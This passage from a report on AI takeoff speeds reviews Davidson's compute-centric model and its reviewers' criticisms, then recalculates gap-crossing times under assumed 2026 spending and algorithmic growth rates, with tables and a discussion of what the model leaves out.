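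Davidson's own analysis comes close to the first half of this test. He moved one input at a time from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value and held the others at his best guesses. The compute requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, ahead of the gap, so it seems to matter even when the gap stays the same. But he didn't freeze the share of chips, and none of the seven inputs on his list is the growth of spending on training runs. The next five all concern research or the use of AI:

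- how much faster research goes when more people or AI systems work on it
- how much algorithms improve in return for more research
- how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
- how much the tasks still left to people hold research back
- how far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run

That suggests that spending growth has a moderate effect in the model, at least within the range of values Davidson considered plausible.

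### Criticisms of the model

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer pointed out a weakness of the one-at-a-time test. An input can matter a lot when the others have their best-guess values and very little when they don't. For example, more headroom saves no time if the gap is very narrow. The reviewer asked Davidson to average each input's effect over many values of the others, and to test inputs in pairs. Requirement and headroom would be an obvious pair.

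The same reviewer argued that the gap is probably wider than Davidson thought, because most of Davidson's evidence gives only a minimum. The comparisons of brain size and IQ, for example, ignore how uneven AI's abilities are, as Davidson concedes. Averaging several minimums gives too low an estimate, so the reviewer would use the largest. If the hardest task for a language model needs 4 OOMs more compute than the easiest, and tasks that require trial-and-error learning need another 4, the gap could exceed 8 OOMs. Spending matters more if the gap is wider, because growth in spending is more likely to slow before AI has crossed it.

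The reviewer also objected to treating better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on compute, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. If that pattern held from 10^24 FLOP up to 10^36, the model would understate the gain from switching to the Transformer by a factor of about 150. It would also understate how much progress slows when training runs stop growing.

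Although the reviewer expected a wider gap, they thought takeoff might well be faster than Davidson predicted, because a clever trick could close the gap within a few years. Their example of an advance that Davidson's model can't represent was "chain of thought" prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. Spending and headroom would matter little to a takeoff of that kind.

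*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues that extra researchers get in each other's way more than Davidson's model assumes. The model raises research effort to a power, with a default of 0.7, so ten times the effort makes research about five times as fast. With the review's alternative power of 0.1, research becomes only 1.3 times as fast, and full automation arrives in 2045 instead of 2040. A commenter got a delay of only two or three years with other settings. Another objection in the comments was that an AI assistant that doubles a researcher's speed doesn't duplicate work as a second researcher would. If the review is right, AI can make up for less of the spending slowdown, so the slowdown lengthens takeoff by more.

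The review also argues that automation will raise world output by less than the model predicts, say 1.5x instead of 2x, which leaves less money for AI. The reviewer accepted, in reply to Davidson, that investors could make up for this by spending a larger share of output. Even if they couldn't, spending would be only 0.12 OOMs lower, which is about two months of progress at the slowest speed calculated below that assumes algorithmic progress doesn't fall.

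*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports that rerunning the model with newer data brings full automation forward from around 2040 to 2030 or earlier. Investment had grown and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson assumed. The post also cites evidence that AI can already automate 1–10% of AI research tasks, and infers that the compute requirement is lower than he thought. The upper part of that range would break the rule that Davidson used to reject runs in 2023, so his distribution of gaps may need redoing too.

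### A recalculation with 2026 growth rates

The following estimate is this report's own and leaves out automation. It changes only the stage of spending growth in which developers cross the same gap. The compute of the largest runs grows 4.5x a year in the rising-share stage and 2.5x in the industry-growth stage. In the saturated stage it grows 1.34x, because chips give 1.3x as much computing per dollar each year and budgets grow 3% with the economy.

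If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, the growth rates and crossing times are:

| Stage | Compute, OOMs a year | Algorithms, OOMs a year | Total, OOMs a year | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising-share | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 3.5 |
| Industry-growth | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 4.6 |
| Saturated | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 6.6 |

Crossing the gap therefore takes almost twice as long after spending has saturated as it does while the share is still rising. But even after saturation, effective compute grows nearly as fast as the 0.64 OOMs a year in the rising-share stage of Davidson's toy model. Algorithms have improved so much faster than he assumed that they make up for almost all of the lost spending growth.

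That holds only if algorithms keep improving just as fast when compute growth slows. The next table adds a case in which algorithmic progress falls in proportion to compute growth, and a middle case in which half of it does. In the middle case, halving compute growth cuts effective compute growth by 39%, just below the 40–50% range found earlier for research that needs both people and experiments. Each cell gives the years needed for a 4-OOM gap, with the years for a 2-OOM gap in brackets.

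| Algorithms at first | When compute growth slows, algorithmic progress | Rising-share | Industry-growth | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | stays the same | 3.5 (1.8) | 4.6 (2.3) | 6.6 (3.3) |
| 3x a year | falls half in proportion | 3.5 (1.8) | 5.1 (2.6) | 9.7 (4.9) |
| 3x a year | falls fully in proportion | 3.5 (1.8) | 5.8 (2.9) | 18.2 (9.1) |
| 6x a year | stays the same | 2.8 (1.4) | 3.4 (1.7) | 4.4 (2.2) |
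| 6x a year | falls half in proportion | 2.8 (1.4) | 3.9 (2.0) | 6.8 (3.4) |
| 6x a year | falls fully in proportion | 2.8 (1.4) | 4.6 (2.3) | 14.4 (7.2) |

The 18-year figure is an extreme because it assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does, and that AI researchers never make up for missing experiments. Algorithmic progress would probably take a few years to adjust. Takeoff speed still depends heavily on how closely algorithmic progress follows compute growth. If the two slow in full proportion, a saturated crossing takes about five times as long as a rising-share crossing, however fast algorithms were improving initially.

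### A crossing that runs through two stages

Real crossings won't fit neatly into one stage. Suppose that developers start to cross a 4-OOM gap at the beginning of 2028. Their share of the world's chips stops rising at the end of 2029, and spending stops outgrowing the economy at the end of 2031. These dates are in line with the timetable given earlier, but the starting date is just an illustration. With algorithms steady at 3x a year, the crossing has two parts:

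first two years: 2 × 1.13 = 2.26 OOMs

remaining 1.74 OOMs: 1.74 / 0.875 = 2.0 years

The crossing takes 4.0 years and ends just before spending saturates. It would have taken 3.5 years if the share had kept rising, so the slowdown adds about half a year.

Suppose that full automation needs 5 more OOMs of effective compute, the difference between Davidson's two versions, and that the gap is still 4 OOMs wide. Developers gain 4.0 of the extra OOMs by the end of 2031 and the last one by August 2033. Crossing the gap then takes 6.6 years, all of it in the saturated stage.

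| When compute growth slows, algorithmic progress | Lower requirement, years | Requirement 5 OOMs higher, years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| falls half in proportion | 4.4 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| falls fully in proportion | 5.7 | 18.2 | 12.6 |

Automation would shrink these differences. If AI's help doubled algorithmic progress on average, to 0.95 OOMs a year in every stage, a 4-OOM gap would take 2.5 years in the rising-share stage and 3.7 in the saturated stage, a difference of 1.2 years, compared with 3.1 without AI's help. That happens to match the drop in Davidson's median, but his figure also includes the effect of a narrower gap.

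### Which inputs matter most

The times vary most with how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, as the last column of the table shows. The width of the gap matters second most. Within a stage, all the times are proportional to that width, so they would be twice as long for a gap of 8 OOMs as for a gap of 4.

Faster algorithmic progress reduces the effect, as long as that progress doesn't depend on compute. If algorithms improve 3x a year, crossing 4 OOMs of effective compute takes 3.1 years longer when AI spending has saturated than when the spending share is still rising. The difference falls to 1.6 years at 6x and 1.1 years at 10x, which is Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress.

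The date when spending saturates also matters a great deal. If spending outgrew the economy until the end of 2036, the crossing with the higher requirement would take 4.9 years, and the difference in length between the two crossings would shrink from 2.6 years to 0.9. The date when the largest developers' share stops rising matters less, since making it a year later shortens the crossing with the lower requirement by only 0.3 years and doesn't change the crossing with the higher one.

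### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute and that developers can find enough training data. It also leaves out late surges in spending and the option of letting AI think for longer instead of training it more. Davidson's main results leave out longer thinking too, which the reviewer considered a serious omission. When Davidson included it, the projected date of full automation moved about five years earlier.

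Davidson adjusted his forecast for some factors his model leaves out. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for sudden jumps, and made takeoffs about 30% longer in general to account for delays in gathering data and deploying AI. His final median was 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. The spending slowdown shifts takeoff by one to three years, which is modest compared with that range.

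Neither his forecast nor the calculation here allows for unusually large deliberate efforts to slow AI down. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks because of safety concerns. A pause that short hardly changes a takeoff of several years, but a pause of a year or more could lengthen takeoff by as much as the end of the rising share does. The delay might be shorter than the pause itself, because chipmakers would keep delivering chips during the pause and developers could start again with a larger run.
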